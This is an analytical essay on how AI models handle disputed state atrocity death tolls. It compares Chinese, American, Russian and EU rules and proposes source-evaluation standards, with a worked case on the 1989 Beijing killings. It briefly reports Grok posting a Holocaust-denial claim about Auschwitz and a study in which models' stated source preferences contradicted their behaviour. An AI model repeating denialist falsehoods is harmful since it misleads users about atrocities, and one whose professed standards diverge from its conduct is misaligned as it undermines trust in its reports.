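These rules allow some corrections of official statements. A model could probably tell users that the leadership's mistakes contributed to the hardships of 1959 to 1961, because the party's own 1981 resolution says so. Giving Yang Jisheng's figure of 36 million deaths would be much riskier. Regulators could treat it as false information or as damage to the national image, and the developer could not easily defend itself by citing a banned book or closed files.

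### The United States

President Donald Trump's executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", signed on 23 July 2025, directs federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Truth-seeking means that models should answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Neutrality means that they should not manipulate answers to favour ideological dogmas, and the order's main example of a dogma is "diversity, equity, and inclusion".

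The order does not define historical accuracy. Its main example is a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and Vikings, in the images it generated. This case is easy because nobody seriously disputes what the Vikings looked like. The order doesn't name anyone to settle harder cases or explain what makes information reliable.

In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance that made the principles a condition of federal contracts. It told agencies to collect documents about how a model works and to give users a way to report answers that break the principles. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. Under the order, an agency that ends a contract because the vendor broke the rules can charge the vendor for removing the model. The order stays in force unless a president revokes it or a court blocks it. It covers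 only federal purchases, so it does not control what models tell the general public.

Neither principle protects official claims from contradiction. On a plain reading, a model that an agency buys should tell users that the Chinese Communist Party's account of the famine is incomplete. American history could be more awkward for a vendor. In March 2025 Trump signed another order, "Restoring Truth and Sanity to American History", which directed the Interior Department to keep its monuments free of content that "inappropriately" disparages Americans. A vendor might reasonably wonder whether an agency would regard a blunt account of slavery as accurate or ideological. But if the agency judged wrongly, the vendor could go to court, and historians could publish their objections.

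### Russia and Europe

Since 2014, Article 354.1 of Russia's criminal code has punished people who deny facts established by the Nuremberg judgment or knowingly spread false information about Soviet conduct in the Second World War. In 2016 a court in Perm fined Vladimir Luzgin 200,000 roubles for reposting a text that stated that the Soviet Union and Germany had jointly attacked Poland in 1939. Germany invaded on 1 September and the Red Army on 17 September, under a secret agreement to divide the country. A 2021 law also prohibits publicly equating the Soviet Union's role in the war with Nazi Germany's.

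An AI that accurately described the invasion of Poland could therefore put whoever offered it in Russia at legal risk, although Luzgin's case was about something he had posted himself. The judges left the Katyn massacre out of the Nuremberg judgment, so the judgment does not protect an accurate account of the massacre.

European laws against denying atrocities are narrow. A 2008 European Union decision requires member states to punish people who publicly deny or grossly trivialise genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes, but only if the victims belonged to a group defined by race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin. The denial must also be likely to incite violence or hatred against such a group. Member states may limit the offence to crimes that a court has established in a final ruling.

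The EU decision's definition of a group excludes many of the people whose deaths governments dispute. The victims of the Great Leap famine were mostly Chinese villagers, and the Khmer Rouge killed many Khmers because of their class or suspected politics. Someone who denied these deaths would not obviously break a law based on the decision.

The European Court of Human Rights has also limited such laws. Switzerland had convicted Doğu Perinçek, a Turkish politician, for calling the Armenian genocide an "international lie". In 2015 the court ruled, by ten votes to seven, that the conviction violated his freedom of expression. It did not decide whether the killings were a genocide.

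Laws against Holocaust denial may also apply to AI. In November 2025 Grok posted in French on the social network X that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were designed for disinfection against typhus, a claim common among Holocaust deniers. Paris prosecutors added the post to an existing investigation of X.

### Who decides what is accurate

| Rules | Main requirement | Who enforces them | Can a model contradict a false official claim? |
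|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Objectivity by default, based on reliable sources | OpenAI | Yes, unless a customer's instructions or local law prevent it |
| Anthropic | Confidence that matches the evidence | Anthropic | Yes, though a customer can make the subject off limits |
| China | Accuracy, together with socialist values and protection of the national image | Regulators, police and courts under party control | Only where the party tolerates it |
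| United States | Truth-seeking and neutrality in models that agencies buy | The agency buying the model | Yes, but the agency judges whether the model complies |
| Russia | No denial of the Nuremberg findings and no "false" claims about Soviet conduct in the war | Prosecutors and courts | At legal risk, on the subjects these laws cover |
| EU countries | No denial of certain crimes where it is likely to incite violence or hatred | Prosecutors and courts, under human rights law | Generally yes, outside those offences |

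Each of these rules depends on somebody's judgement of what happened. The Chinese measures and the American order both call for accuracy, but a mistake would be much easier to correct under the American order. If each government insisted on a false death toll, an American agency might cancel a contract over a model that gave the true figure, but the developer could still sell the model to everyone else. In China the same authorities could block the model, ban books that gave the true figure and keep the files closed, so the mistake could last for decades.

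It also matters whose reputation a law protects. Germany punishes people who deny the crimes of an earlier German government, so its law protects an account that damages Germany's reputation. Luzgin's conviction in Russia protected a flattering account of the Soviet Union, whose files Russia inherited. A reader therefore has much more reason to suspect that the Russian law protects an account with weak evidence behind it.

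Agreement with an account is weak evidence for it when people are coerced into agreeing, including by law, even if the account is true. Germany bans Holocaust denial, but the United States and Britain have no law specifically against it, so the agreement of historians there does not depend on the German law.

If a company offers one model in many countries, its rules may conflict with local law. If a Russian user asked who invaded Poland in 1939, the company could give the accurate answer and accept the legal risk, block the question and explain that local law restricts the answer, or train the model to leave out the Soviet invasion. Users would be least likely to notice the omission.

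## Proposed standards and the objections to them

In their rules, AI companies ask their models to be objective or to match their confidence to the evidence, but don't explain how to do this when the accused state holds most of the evidence. People who count the dead in current wars face the same difficulty, and some have published detailed rules.

Under the UN's *Guidance on Casualty Recording*, recorders should assess the reliability of every source, verify each incident and be open about their methods. Every Casualty's *Having a transparent methodology*, part of a set of standards from 2016, requires recorders to publish their definitions and explain which deaths they include. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a Swedish university project, counts deaths in organised violence since 1989. *UCDP Battle-related Deaths Dataset Codebook* (Pettersson, 2026) explains how the project estimates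 death tolls, and *UCDP Georeferenced Event Dataset Codebook* (Högbladh, 2026) explains how it records each event and its sources.

Nobody wrote these rules for AI, but several of them transfer well. The other standards in the table are inferences from how historians work.

| Standard | Historical method behind it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Say who controlled the record and what remains closed | Provenance, and care with arguments from silence | Inferred, though Every Casualty requires recorders to describe their sources |
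| 2. Answer separately whether it happened, how many died, who ordered it and what to call it | Source criticism, claim by claim | Inferred, though the UN separates recording a death from finding a crime |
| 3. Count independent origins, not repetitions | Tracing copies back to their source | Published by the UN and Högbladh |
| 4. Give official denials little weight and admissions more, after checking who gains | Statements against interest | Inferred |
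| 5. Ask what a record was made for before using its figures | Asking why a source exists | Inferred |
| 6. Give a range with its method, and never average an official figure with an independent one | Demographic reconstruction with stated assumptions | Ranges published by Pettersson; the ban on averaging inferred |
| 7. Give the same substance in every language | Comparing editions and translations | Inferred, partly from studies of AI models |
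| 8. Apply the same tests to every state | The objective historian of the Irving judgment | Published by the UN, for recording deaths |
| 9. Say what evidence would change the answer | Predicting what missing records contain | Published in *Predicting The Past*, for historians |

### Who controlled the record

On China's famine, an AI would meet the first standard by saying in one sentence that the Communist Party kept the registers, released the national figures and still withholds many local files. A user who knows this can see why the death toll is given as a range.

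People may apply the label "state-controlled" selectively. Tim Hayward, in *The Applied Epistemology of Official Stories* (2023), points out that people normally call something an "official story" only when someone doubts it. They don't use the phrase for the rule that British drivers keep left. Similarly, an AI trained mostly on English text might attach a warning to every Chinese archive but none to Britain's colonial files, although British officials burned some of those and hid others.

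The definition of a controlled record helps here because it depends on who has a stake in the answer, not on the country. Britain's hidden files on Kenya fit the definition, while a Chinese civil register usually doesn't if the question is when an ordinary person was born.

A further safeguard is to apply the same tests to every state. The UN asks recorders to investigate all the deaths they cover "with equal thoroughness". A developer could check a model by giving it the same invented documents twice, with the countries' names swapped, and comparing the answers. UCDP's rule leaves more room for bias because Högbladh allows government publications "where considered reliable", with truth commissions as the example. The outcome therefore depends partly on which governments the staff trust. Weekly meetings to resolve inconsistencies reduce this risk but can't remove a bias that all the staff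 share.

Someone might object that treating all states equally creates a false equivalence between democracies and dictatorships. But asking the same question about each state can produce different answers. Elderly Kenyans could sue Britain and force it to disclose files, while Chinese famine survivors have no court where they could do the same. A harder problem is that journalists and historians have documented some governments far more thoroughly than others, so an AI that applied identical tests would still know more about the crimes of open countries. Telling users where its evidence is thin would only partly correct for this.

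### Denials and untestable beliefs

An accuser who ignores a government's denials and blames missing documents on a cover-up may have made the accusation impossible to disprove. *The Warped Epistemology of Conspiracy Theories* (Blog of the APA, 2020) describes conspiracy theories as the only theories that predict an absence of evidence for them, and even the presence of evidence against them. Accusations against a secretive state can look similar, because they too may predict missing documents and official denials.

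Rejecting every claim that a government has hidden evidence would go too far, because governments sometimes do hide it. In 1950, that rule would have meant rejecting the claim that the Soviet Union was responsible for Katyn. A better standard limits what a suspicious reader may infer. A denial that is about equally likely whether the accusation is true or false is weak evidence for either side, and so is a closed file from a government that closes nearly everything. The accusation then has to rest on positive evidence, such as the people missing from China's censuses.

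It also helps to ask how many people a theory requires someone to distrust. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories* (2020) notes that only theories about pervasive influence on public institutions require widespread scepticism. It adds that a conspiracy is less likely to exist if it has to include the experts. Someone who believes that the Chinese Communist Party withholds famine files has to distrust one organisation on one subject. Li Shenming's claim that hostile Western forces fabricated the figure of thirty million famine deaths requires far more distrust, because foreign demographers, Chinese statisticians and the editors of local gazetteers would all have to be lying or badly mistaken.

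Suppose a theory requires five separate groups to keep a secret, and each has a 50 per cent chance of keeping it. If the groups act independently, the chance that all five succeed is about 3 per cent. An AI should therefore become more doubtful each time a theory has to add another group of liars to explain new evidence.

The ninth standard makes a belief easier to test. For the famine, an AI could say that its estimate would fall sharply if registers showed that millions of villagers who disappeared from the rolls in 1960 were living elsewhere. The estimate would rise if police files recorded more deaths than the gazetteers in lightly affected counties as well as in the worst ones. The party can prevent both tests by keeping these records closed, so an AI should also name a test that needs no permission, such as checking for errors in how demographers used the published age data.

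Admissions need supporting documents too, especially when a government gains by blaming its predecessor.

### Copies and purposes

The UN uses the term "circular reporting" for information that seems to come from several sources but traces back to one, such as a news agency's story printed in several newspapers. It warns that the risk increases when there are few sources. UCDP's database has one field for the organisation that published a report and another for where the information came from, such as "police", "eyewitnesses" or "rebel spokesman". An AI that searches the web could also record both the publisher and the original source, and count only the original sources.

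Tracing sources is much harder when the model answers from pretraining, because it usually can't tell where a sentence came from. It should then say that it has not traced the sources, and not treat a claim's familiarity as evidence. Even a careful list of sources can miss a shared origin, since two eyewitnesses may have heard the same rumour.

Developers also cannot assume that a model that can explain the standard will follow it. Schuster and colleagues asked 13 models which of two sources was more credible, and compared the replies with how the models chose between conflicting facts. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the model's stated preference was significantly opposed to its behaviour. Developers therefore need to test how a model handles copied documents instead of relying on its answers about copying.

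Agreement among AI models is weak corroboration, since many have learned from similar text. Letting the models consult each other can weaken it further. *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (2026) reports this effect for medical questions. If three models agree about a massacre after reading each other's answers, the second and third may add no evidence beyond the first.

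The fifth standard is to ask what a record was for. Nicholas Timasheff made a good estimate of the Gulag's size by asking this about Soviet election data. But officials often have several purposes, as camp commandants did when they reported prisoner numbers, so a sceptic can find a motive for an error in either direction. Knowing an official's purpose can help an AI decide what to check, but it doesn't establish how large any error is, so the AI shouldn't raise or lower a figure because of a motive alone.

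### Ranges instead of averages

Pettersson explains that UCDP gives low, best and high figures for deaths in battle each year. When reports disagree, coders base the best estimate on the source they judge most reliable. If they can't decide, they normally use the lower figure. The high figure can include a plausible claim from a source that may be biased. The range is deliberately lopsided. Pettersson considers it very unlikely that fewer people died than the best estimate, but possible that more died than the high figure.

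An AI could usefully copy the three figures but should not copy the rule for ties. When a state is accused of mass killing, its own figure is usually the lowest, so choosing the lower figure would favour the accused. Cautious counting causes problems in ordinary wars too. According to *The Underreported Death Toll of Wars* (2026), which draws on a survey of UCDP's coders, such data probably contain bias of unknown size. If an AI can't decide between two figures, it should give both and say where each came from.

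Averaging, which seems fairer, lets a government change the result by promoting a lower figure. The average of Sun Jingxian's 3.66 million famine deaths and Yang Jisheng's 36 million is 19.8 million. If the party had promoted a figure of one million instead of Sun's, the average would have fallen to 18.5 million. The first average happens to fall within the range of serious estimates, but neither man's evidence supports it.

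Statisticians can reasonably reply that averaging several estimates often gives a more accurate figure, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. This works when the errors are largely independent and no more likely to be high than low. A government trying to protect its reputation makes errors mostly in one direction, and demographers who use the same census share that census's errors.

A ban on averaging would still let an AI use official figures. The population count that Cambodia's Vietnamese-backed government made in 1980, for example, was probably quite accurate, and an AI could use it without averaging it with other figures.

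### Long caveats and plain facts

An answer that followed all nine standards at full length would be tiresome to read. It could also mislead, because a user who reads six qualifications before the death toll may conclude that historians are unsure whether anyone died. Ortu and colleagues guarded against this in their test of historical answers. Under their instructions, an answer fails if it uses vague or softened language to play down harm, or if it leaves out essential facts. To pass, it must convey how serious the event was and who the key actors were.

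The solution is to state the established facts first, without qualifications, and attach each caveat only to the claim it affects. An AI could answer a question about the Great Leap famine in three sentences: "A famine caused mainly by government policy killed at least 15 million people in China between 1958 and 1962. Most serious estimates range from 17 to 36 million. The Communist Party held the records and keeps many of them closed, so historians may still revise the number." The AI would use the other standards to reach this answer and could explain them if the user asked.

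Answering the four questions separately also helps. The UN lets recorders count a death before they can identify the victim or decide whether anyone broke the law. Similarly, an AI can be certain that a massacre happened but unsure who ordered it. "Historians have not found the order" could sound like an acquittal, so the AI should also say whether the relevant files are open and what is known about responsibility at lower levels.

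Some questions can't be fully separated. For example, whether to call a killing genocide depends partly on what the killers intended, so an AI has to explain that connection when a user asks whether the term applies.

*Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (2026) describes a way developers can also train models to be only as specific as their knowledge allows. A model that could not support "32.5 million" might answer "tens of millions". But the paper warns that such models may give coarser answers, or refuse more often, about regions that are underrepresented in their data. Censorship is one reason a region may be underrepresented, so a government that suppressed books about an atrocity could benefit from a vaguer account of it. An AI that gives a rough figure because the records are closed should state that reason.

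### One history in every language

Guey and colleagues warn that students in Lisbon who ask an AI in Portuguese about the invention of the aeroplane may learn about Alberto Santos-Dumont, a Brazilian pioneer, while students who ask in English may not. Neither group will know that the language affected the answer. They found wide differences between models, which suggests that developers can change this behaviour.

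The seventh standard would make them do so, but a common standard has a serious drawback. If a few models gave everyone the same account, a mistake in it would reach every country at once. People would repeat the account in articles and schoolbooks, and later models would learn from those. Historians could then find sources agreeing everywhere without realising that they all relied on one answer. Local knowledge might also disappear if developers simply translated the English version.

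*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), which examines when variety in AI answers is desirable, supports part of the standard. It treats variation as the main failure on factual questions, because they have one correct answer or a small set of them. The number of people who died in a famine, for example, does not depend on the user's language. Variety is valuable, however, in answers about what the famine meant to a village or a nation. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) classes the loss of ambiguity as a source of risks to knowledge, which is a reason for an AI to explain that a name is disputed instead of silently choosing one.

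An AI can best give answers with the same substance in every language by combining the strongest evidence from all of them. An English answer about printing should mention Bi Sheng as well as Gutenberg, and a Chinese answer about the famine should include research that China has banned. This would make many answers less parochial. Models could still share mistakes, so developers should publish their standards and avoid training their models on each other's answers about disputed events.

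### Deferring to scholars or weighing the evidence

All these standards assume that an AI should judge evidence to some extent. Someone could object that it should only report what scholars have concluded. Choosing between these two approaches is the main decision in designing such a system.

The case for deferring to historians is strong. Historians have handled the files and met the witnesses, while a model has only text about them. Models also give too much weight to repeated claims and to impossible statistics. Historians' mistakes are easier to catch because they appear in print. Users can check a statement about what scholars believe more easily than a model's own conclusion.

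Hayward discusses a qualified version of this position from another philosopher, Neil Levy, who holds that people should defer to an institution that claims authority on a subject if and only if the other institutions of civil society accept its claim. In a one-party state, this condition gives the official account little support, because the party also controls the universities and newspapers that endorse it. The condition gives much more support to historians in a country where courts, journalists and rival universities are free to contradict them.

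#### When agreement shows knowledge

Even free scholars can agree for bad reasons. In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, the philosopher Boaz Miller describes a 1956 report on radiation by leading American geneticists. They disagreed about safe levels but hid this from the public because they feared that physicists would take over the subject and thought the public would cope badly with uncertainty.

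Miller argues that a consensus probably reflects knowledge when three conditions are all reasonably well met: the scholars share standards of evidence and mean the same thing by their main terms, they rely on varied kinds of evidence that seem to agree, and they come from varied social backgrounds.

Each condition addresses a different problem. Two historians who both put China's "losses" at 40 million do not agree if only one includes births that never happened. Researchers who all depend on one census lack varied evidence. Background matters because people with a common loyalty may make the same mistake.

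Miriam Solomon has argued that different biases can lead to the same conclusion, so diversity among those who agree is not enough. An anti-communist writer, a publisher hoping for a record figure and a Chinese reformer who blames Mao might all prefer a high death toll. Miller therefore looks at the evidence as well as the people who agree.

Miller also discusses Alvin Goldman's view that another expert's agreement adds support only if that expert reached the conclusion at least partly independently. A hundred followers who believe whatever a guru tells them add nothing to the guru's word. Miller accepts the intuition but thinks the requirement is too strict for research, because scholars who divide up the work and criticise each other can be more reliable than isolated individuals. Li Chengrui's check of Ansley Coale's model of famine deaths was useful even though it used no new data.

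A little dissent can make a consensus more convincing. Dellsén argues in *Consensus versus Unanimity* that unanimity may be a sign that experts copied the majority. In the early twentieth century, several French physicists reported seeing "N-rays", a form of radiation that does not exist, after their respected colleague René Blondlot announced that he had discovered them.

Suppose a group of experts is equally likely to have copied the majority or to have judged independently, and that the probability of complete unanimity is 0.9 if they copied and 0.2 if they judged independently. If everyone agrees, the chance that they copied rises from 50 to about 82 per cent. If a few dissent, it falls to about 11 per cent. These probabilities are illustrative. Dellsén excludes questions that experts could hardly get wrong, such as whether the Earth is round, so near-total agreement that the Holocaust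 happened is no reason for suspicion. A government could exploit this reasoning by allowing a few harmless dissenters.

*Trusting Expert Consensus*, a forum post, proposes a simpler test, which is to discount experts whose opinions you could have predicted from information unrelated to the truth. If a historian's nationality were enough to predict their estimate of famine deaths, the estimate would deserve less weight. But nationality predicts it only partly, since mainland journals have published some of the highest figures.

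An AI that defers must also do more than count votes. *No Testimonial Route to Consensus* (2012) warns of serious problems with deferring to majorities. One well-known problem arises when questions are linked. Suppose three historians agree that a leader is to blame for a famine only if he knew about it and could have stopped it.

| | Did he know? | Could he have stopped it? | Is he to blame? |
|---|---|---|---|
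| First historian | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second historian | Yes | No | No |
| Third historian | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

An AI that reported the majority on every question would contradict itself. It should report the historians' reasons and explain where they differ.

#### The case for weighing

Deferring to scholars works badly when a state has influenced them or holds all their evidence. In the passage quoted by Vridar, Aviezer Tucker warns that academic institutions have been "too susceptible to political threats and manipulation", and gives German universities under the Nazis as an example. He also imagines a subject with only four specialists: a professor, her assistant, her former student and a junior colleague who needs her vote for tenure. Their shared view may be correct, but an outsider has to examine their reasoning to find out.

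The historian Richard Carrier, commenting on the same post, objects that even Tucker's conditions can mislead, because a whole field can be captured. He thinks outsiders should examine what a consensus rests on. Another commenter complains that the conditions only shift the argument to whether a group of scholars meets them. Both have a point, because an AI can't defer to scholars without first judging which of them are free and what evidence they have.

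Hayward goes further and argues that a serious public challenge to an official story should suspend the presumption that the story is true. He recommends "critical receptiveness" instead of automatic deference. This is sensible, but a government can organise a challenge itself, as China's did when party journals promoted Sun's articles. An AI should therefore re-examine the evidence after such a challenge, but the challenge alone should not make it less confident in the official story.

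The better method depends on the state of the scholarship.

| State of the scholarship | Better approach |
|---|---|
| Many free scholars with varied backgrounds and independent evidence | Defer to their shared conclusion |
| Free scholars who all rely on one controlled record | Report their conclusion, but weigh the record and widen the range |
| Scholars who risk punishment for one answer | Weigh their arguments, and give more credit to those who contradict the official line |
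| Very few scholars, or none | Weigh the evidence directly, and be less confident |

By default, an AI should report the conclusions of scholars who can work freely, and weigh the evidence for itself to check whether they deserve deference. If it still disagrees, it should give their view first and present its own as a doubt that the user can check. For example, an AI can safely point out that Cormac Ó Gráda overstated how far Frank Dikötter had raised an earlier famine estimate, because anyone can confirm the arithmetic. It should be much more reluctant to claim that its own estimate of the death toll is better than every demographer's.

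### Recent events

Historians may need decades to study an atrocity, but people ask an AI about it the day it happens. At that point the AI has no scholarship to defer to, and the accused government may be the first to publish an account.

In such cases, the UN human rights office checks each part of an incident against several kinds of source. According to UNOG Newsroom's *UN Human Rights Office on recording civilian casualties*, the office usually asks whether there are "reasonable grounds to believe" that something happened. This standard is lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt, and it suits an AI that is describing events rather than convicting anyone. In Haiti, the office's record of 160 prisoner deaths in 2022 led to an investigation.

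A lower standard makes mistakes more likely, so the AI has to state clearly what its figure covers. A UN report on Libya from January 2019 is a good model, because it included only the civilian deaths and injuries that UN staff had documented and described the figures as probably incomplete and subject to change. An AI should also give the date of its latest evidence. UCDP revises its figures every year and adds deaths that truth commissions discover much later, so an early count can be far too low even if nobody was dishonest.

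Sometimes nobody can produce a reliable count. The UN guidance allows recorders to change what they publish or to stop counting. It also asks them to consider whether partial information from an area under an "information lock-down" is still worth releasing with caveats. The human rights office at one point stopped trying to produce casualty figures for Syria because reliable information was so hard to get. In such cases, an AI can still report well-supported individual killings without giving a total. It should explain that investigators could not count the dead, since users might otherwise assume that few people died.

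## A worked case: the number killed in Beijing in June 1989

Published figures for how many people the Chinese army killed when it cleared Beijing on 3 and 4 June 1989 range from about 200 to more than 10,000. The army, the police and the hospitals all answered to the accused government, so the case tests most of the nine standards.

The protests, led by students and centred on Tiananmen Square, had lasted seven weeks. The government declared martial law on 20 May, but crowds blocked the troops, who withdrew after a few days. On the night of 3 June the army came back with live ammunition. Timothy Brook, a historian who wrote a book about the crackdown, says in PBS Frontline's *Eyewitness to Tiananmen Spring* that when soldiers first fired at Muxidi, west of the square, people thought they were using rubber bullets. He says casualties began to reach nearby hospitals within 10 or 15 minutes.

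### The government's count

On 30 June Beijing's mayor, Chen Xitong, told a meeting of China's parliament that "more than 200" people had died, including 36 undergraduates, according to Radio Free Asia's *Chinese Army 'Spared No-one' in 1989 Mass Killings in Beijing*. He said more than 3,000 civilians had been injured. Amnesty International's *The 1989 Tiananmen crackdown* notes that the official report also mentioned several dozen dead soldiers. PBS Frontline's *Do You Remember Tiananmen?* (2009) gives the official totals as 241 dead, including soldiers, and 7,000 wounded.

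The government could collect reports from every hospital, police station and army unit, but it wanted the number to look small. Its figure is therefore good evidence that at least 200 or so people died, but weak evidence that the total was no higher.

The figures for the wounded add to the doubt. If only a little over 3,000 of the 7,000 wounded were civilians, most were soldiers and police. The National Security Archive's *Tiananmen Square, 1989* summarises a cable of 22 June in which the American embassy reviewed eyewitness accounts and called it "inconceivable" that the military had suffered more casualties than civilians.

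### The Red Cross figure

Many accounts attribute the figure of 2,600 dead to the Chinese Red Cross. PBS Frontline reports that the Red Cross announced it and immediately retracted it under government pressure. Hong Kong Free Press (2017) gives the number as 2,700 and dates the announcement to early on 4 June. But on 21 June 1989 the New York Times reporter Nicholas Kristof wrote that the Red Cross denied ever giving such a figure. The China Project's *No, 10,000 were not killed in China’s 1989 Tiananmen crackdown* (2017) quotes his explanation that the number seemed to come from two rumours, one that 2,600 students were missing and another that 2,600 students were dead.

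The denial proves little, because the Red Cross could hardly have stood by the figure even if it had counted carefully. Kristof's explanation gives more reason to doubt the figure, because a number is probably a rumour if it stays the same while its meaning shifts from missing students to dead students to all the dead. None of these accounts explains how anyone counted the bodies.

The same number then appeared in other estimates. An American situation report of 4 June gave a range of 500 to 2,600 deaths, and the embassy's cable of 22 June called 2,600 military and civilian deaths "not an unreasonable estimate". A diplomat quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Western Analysts Seek Evidence* put the toll above 2,000 but cited the Red Cross figure when pressed. The embassy's opinion adds a little evidence, since its staff had gathered eyewitness accounts, but none of these estimates is a separate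 count.

### Hospitals, cartridges and witnesses

*Army Clears Tiananmen Square* (The Pulitzer Prizes), Kristof's first report, stated that three hospitals had received at least 68 civilian bodies and that four others had received bodies but would not give numbers. A fuller tally of hospital records reached 478 dead. Doctors saw the bodies and had little reason to exaggerate the number, so the hospital figures are probably the best evidence of scale from the time. They would miss anyone whose body never reached a hospital, and could count a person twice if an ambulance moved the body between hospitals. Kristof estimated that month that 400 to 800 civilians had been killed.

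Western military analysts searched the streets for cartridges and bullets. They found scores of marks from heavy machine-gun fire at chest height on buildings along Changan Avenue, which runs past the square. One of them told the Los Angeles Times that 1,000 deaths was a conservative minimum and that 2,500 did not seem exaggerated. The marks show that soldiers fired at body height, but not how many people they hit.

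Robin Munro, a Human Rights Watch observer, stayed in the square until after six in the morning. In The Nation's *Remembering Tiananmen Square*, written about a year later, he estimated that perhaps 1,000 people had died, most of them workers and other ordinary residents.

These estimates share some of the same sources, because reporters, diplomats and researchers visited some of the same places and talked to each other. Philip Cunningham, who worked with the BBC's crew, recalls in *Tiananmen was a tragedy Beijing won’t face up to* (South China Morning Post) that the BBC shared information with British diplomats.

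### The cable that gave 10,000

On 5 June Britain's ambassador, Alan Donald, sent London a secret cable estimating that at least 10,000 civilians had been killed. The cable became widely known in December 2017. According to the BBC's *Tiananmen Square protest death toll 'was 10,000'*, Donald's informant had heard this from "a close friend who is currently a member of the State Council", China's cabinet. The figure had passed through at least two people before Donald wrote it down.

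Some news reports left the informant out of this chain. Newshub's *Tiananmen Square massacre cable makes chilling '10,000 killed' claim* (2017) described the friend on the State Council as Donald's own source. The BBC understood Donald to be vouching for the informant's reliability, while The Independent thought he meant the council member's. In either case, nobody knows how the council member arrived at the figure one day after the killings.

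Other parts of the cable look unreliable. It described armoured vehicles mowing down students in the square, but reporters who stayed there watched the students walk out. It also said some council members thought civil war was imminent, but by 7 June an American intelligence summary had found few, if any, significant clashes between army units. The cable blamed the atrocities on the 27th Army, and the American summary mentioned rumours that some leaders wanted that unit to take most of the blame. An official who also wanted this would have had a motive to pass on the worst stories.

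The number was already circulating on 4 June, when embassy staff reported that angry residents were claiming more than 10,000 deaths at Tiananmen. The South China Morning Post adds that "ten thousand" in Chinese often just means "a great many".

People who defend the figure can point to another, 10,454, which a Hong Kong magazine published in 2014. It reportedly came from American files citing Chinese leadership documents that sources in the martial-law troops had passed on. The China scholar Jean-Pierre Cabestan, apparently referring to these files, called the British and American figures "pretty independent". But both come from unnamed people with supposed access to the leadership, so they may share an origin, and the second figure is no more reliable for being exact.

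Donald later lowered his estimate to between 2,700 and 3,400, as the former student leader Feng Congde pointed out to Newshub. *Tiananmen Square*, a page updated in 2026 by the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, still cites the cable for "up to 10,000" deaths, although the cable gave 10,000 as a minimum.

### The families' list

Ding Zilin and Zhang Xianling each lost a son to army gunfire. In the early 1990s they began looking for other bereaved families, and the group became known as the Tiananmen Mothers. An early version of their list of the dead had 155 names. By August 2011 it had 202, according to Human Rights in China's *An Interview with a Tiananmen Mother*.

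Entries give details that others could check, such as age, workplace and how the person died. In one entry on Human Rights in China's copy of the list, a student crossed a line that troops were enforcing at Nanchizi, near the square, and a soldier shot him in the back. About two hours later, the police, who had found his student card, told his university to collect the body. The police therefore identified at least some of the dead and probably kept records of them.

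The relatives want the government to admit that it did wrong, which gives them a motive to emphasise the killing. But inventing a victim would be risky for them, because the police watch them closely and could expose a false name.

The list is certainly incomplete. Victim number 202, Chen Yongting, came from a poor family in a remote mountain village. Human Rights in China's *Chen Yongting, Son of the Earth* (2014) explains that the group learned of him only after an activist sent photographs of his student card and grave in 2008 or 2009. Zhang told the International Business Times, in *Tiananmen mothers won't let memory of their dead fade*, that she believes the group has found about a tenth of the dead. That would imply roughly 2,000 deaths, but the fraction is her guess.

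The list also casts doubt on the official count of a little over 200 civilian deaths, because a few relatives under surveillance are very unlikely to have found nearly everyone who died. In 2008 their list included 71 students, about twice the government's 36, though the government counted only university students and the relatives may also have counted schoolchildren.

| Figure | Who gave it | How they could know | What they might gain | Independent? | Kind of figure |
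|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 241, including soldiers | Chinese government | Hospital, police and army reports | A smaller scandal | Yes, but outsiders can't check it | Admitted minimum |
| 202 | Tiananmen Mothers | Relatives, documents, graves | An official admission of wrongdoing | Yes | Documented minimum |
| 478 | Tally of hospital records | Bodies | Little | Largely | Minimum, if nobody was counted twice |
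| 400 to 800 civilians | Kristof | Hospitals and interviews | A reputation for accuracy | Partly | Estimate |
| Up to 1,000 | Munro | His own observation and other witnesses | Support for human rights work | Partly | Estimate |
| 1,000 to 2,500 | A Western military analyst | Cartridges, bullet marks, conversations | Unclear | Partly | Estimate |
| 2,600 | Attributed to the Red Cross | Possibly hospital reports | Unclear | Unknown | Withdrawn count or rumour |
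| 10,000 or more | A State Council member, through an informant | Unknown | Possibly damage to rivals | Doubtful | Rumour |

### The square and the streets

At about five in the morning, the students around the monument in the square agreed to leave. Munro watched from 25 yards away as they filed out. A Spanish television crew left with the last of them and saw nobody killed there. Several famous stories of a slaughter at the monument were false. The student leader Wuer Kaixi, for example, described seeing about 200 students shot, but he had left in a van several hours earlier.

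But soldiers had killed people in and around the square earlier that night. A doctor in a medical tent there told Munro that five people had died in his hands in about an hour. After the students left, tanks crushed 11 of them at Liubukou, about half a mile away. Wu Renhua, who later became a historian of the crackdown, saw this, according to the Independent Chinese PEN Center's *The Historian of the Tiananmen Movement and the June Fourth Massacre*. An informant gave the American embassy a similar account within three weeks. Fang Zheng, another student, lost both legs there.

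Soldiers therefore probably killed none of the students as they left the monument. Chinese officials expanded this into a broader claim that was false. In July 1989 Li Zhiyun, an army political officer, told foreign military attachés that "nobody was killed or wounded on Tiananmen", according to Hong Kong Free Press. He also denied that there had been a massacre at all, and blamed stray bullets for 200 deaths. The writer Lao Gui, who was in the square that night, called this "using one truth to cover up ten falsehoods".

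Officials used film in the same way. State television repeatedly showed the same two minutes of students leaving peacefully, although an officer told reporters that clearing the square had taken an hour. It also showed a crowd killing a soldier, but Western military sources told the Los Angeles Times that the full tape began with him shooting three people.

Because the event is known as the "Tiananmen Square massacre," someone who learns that few people died in the square itself may conclude that the whole story is false. An AI should therefore say where people died as well as how many.

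### Building the answer

The army certainly killed many unarmed civilians, mostly on the roads leading to the square. Reporters, residents, doctors and diplomats saw the shooting or its results, and the government admits more than 200 deaths.

The documented minimum is the 202 people on the families' list. The hospital tally makes a toll above 400 very likely.

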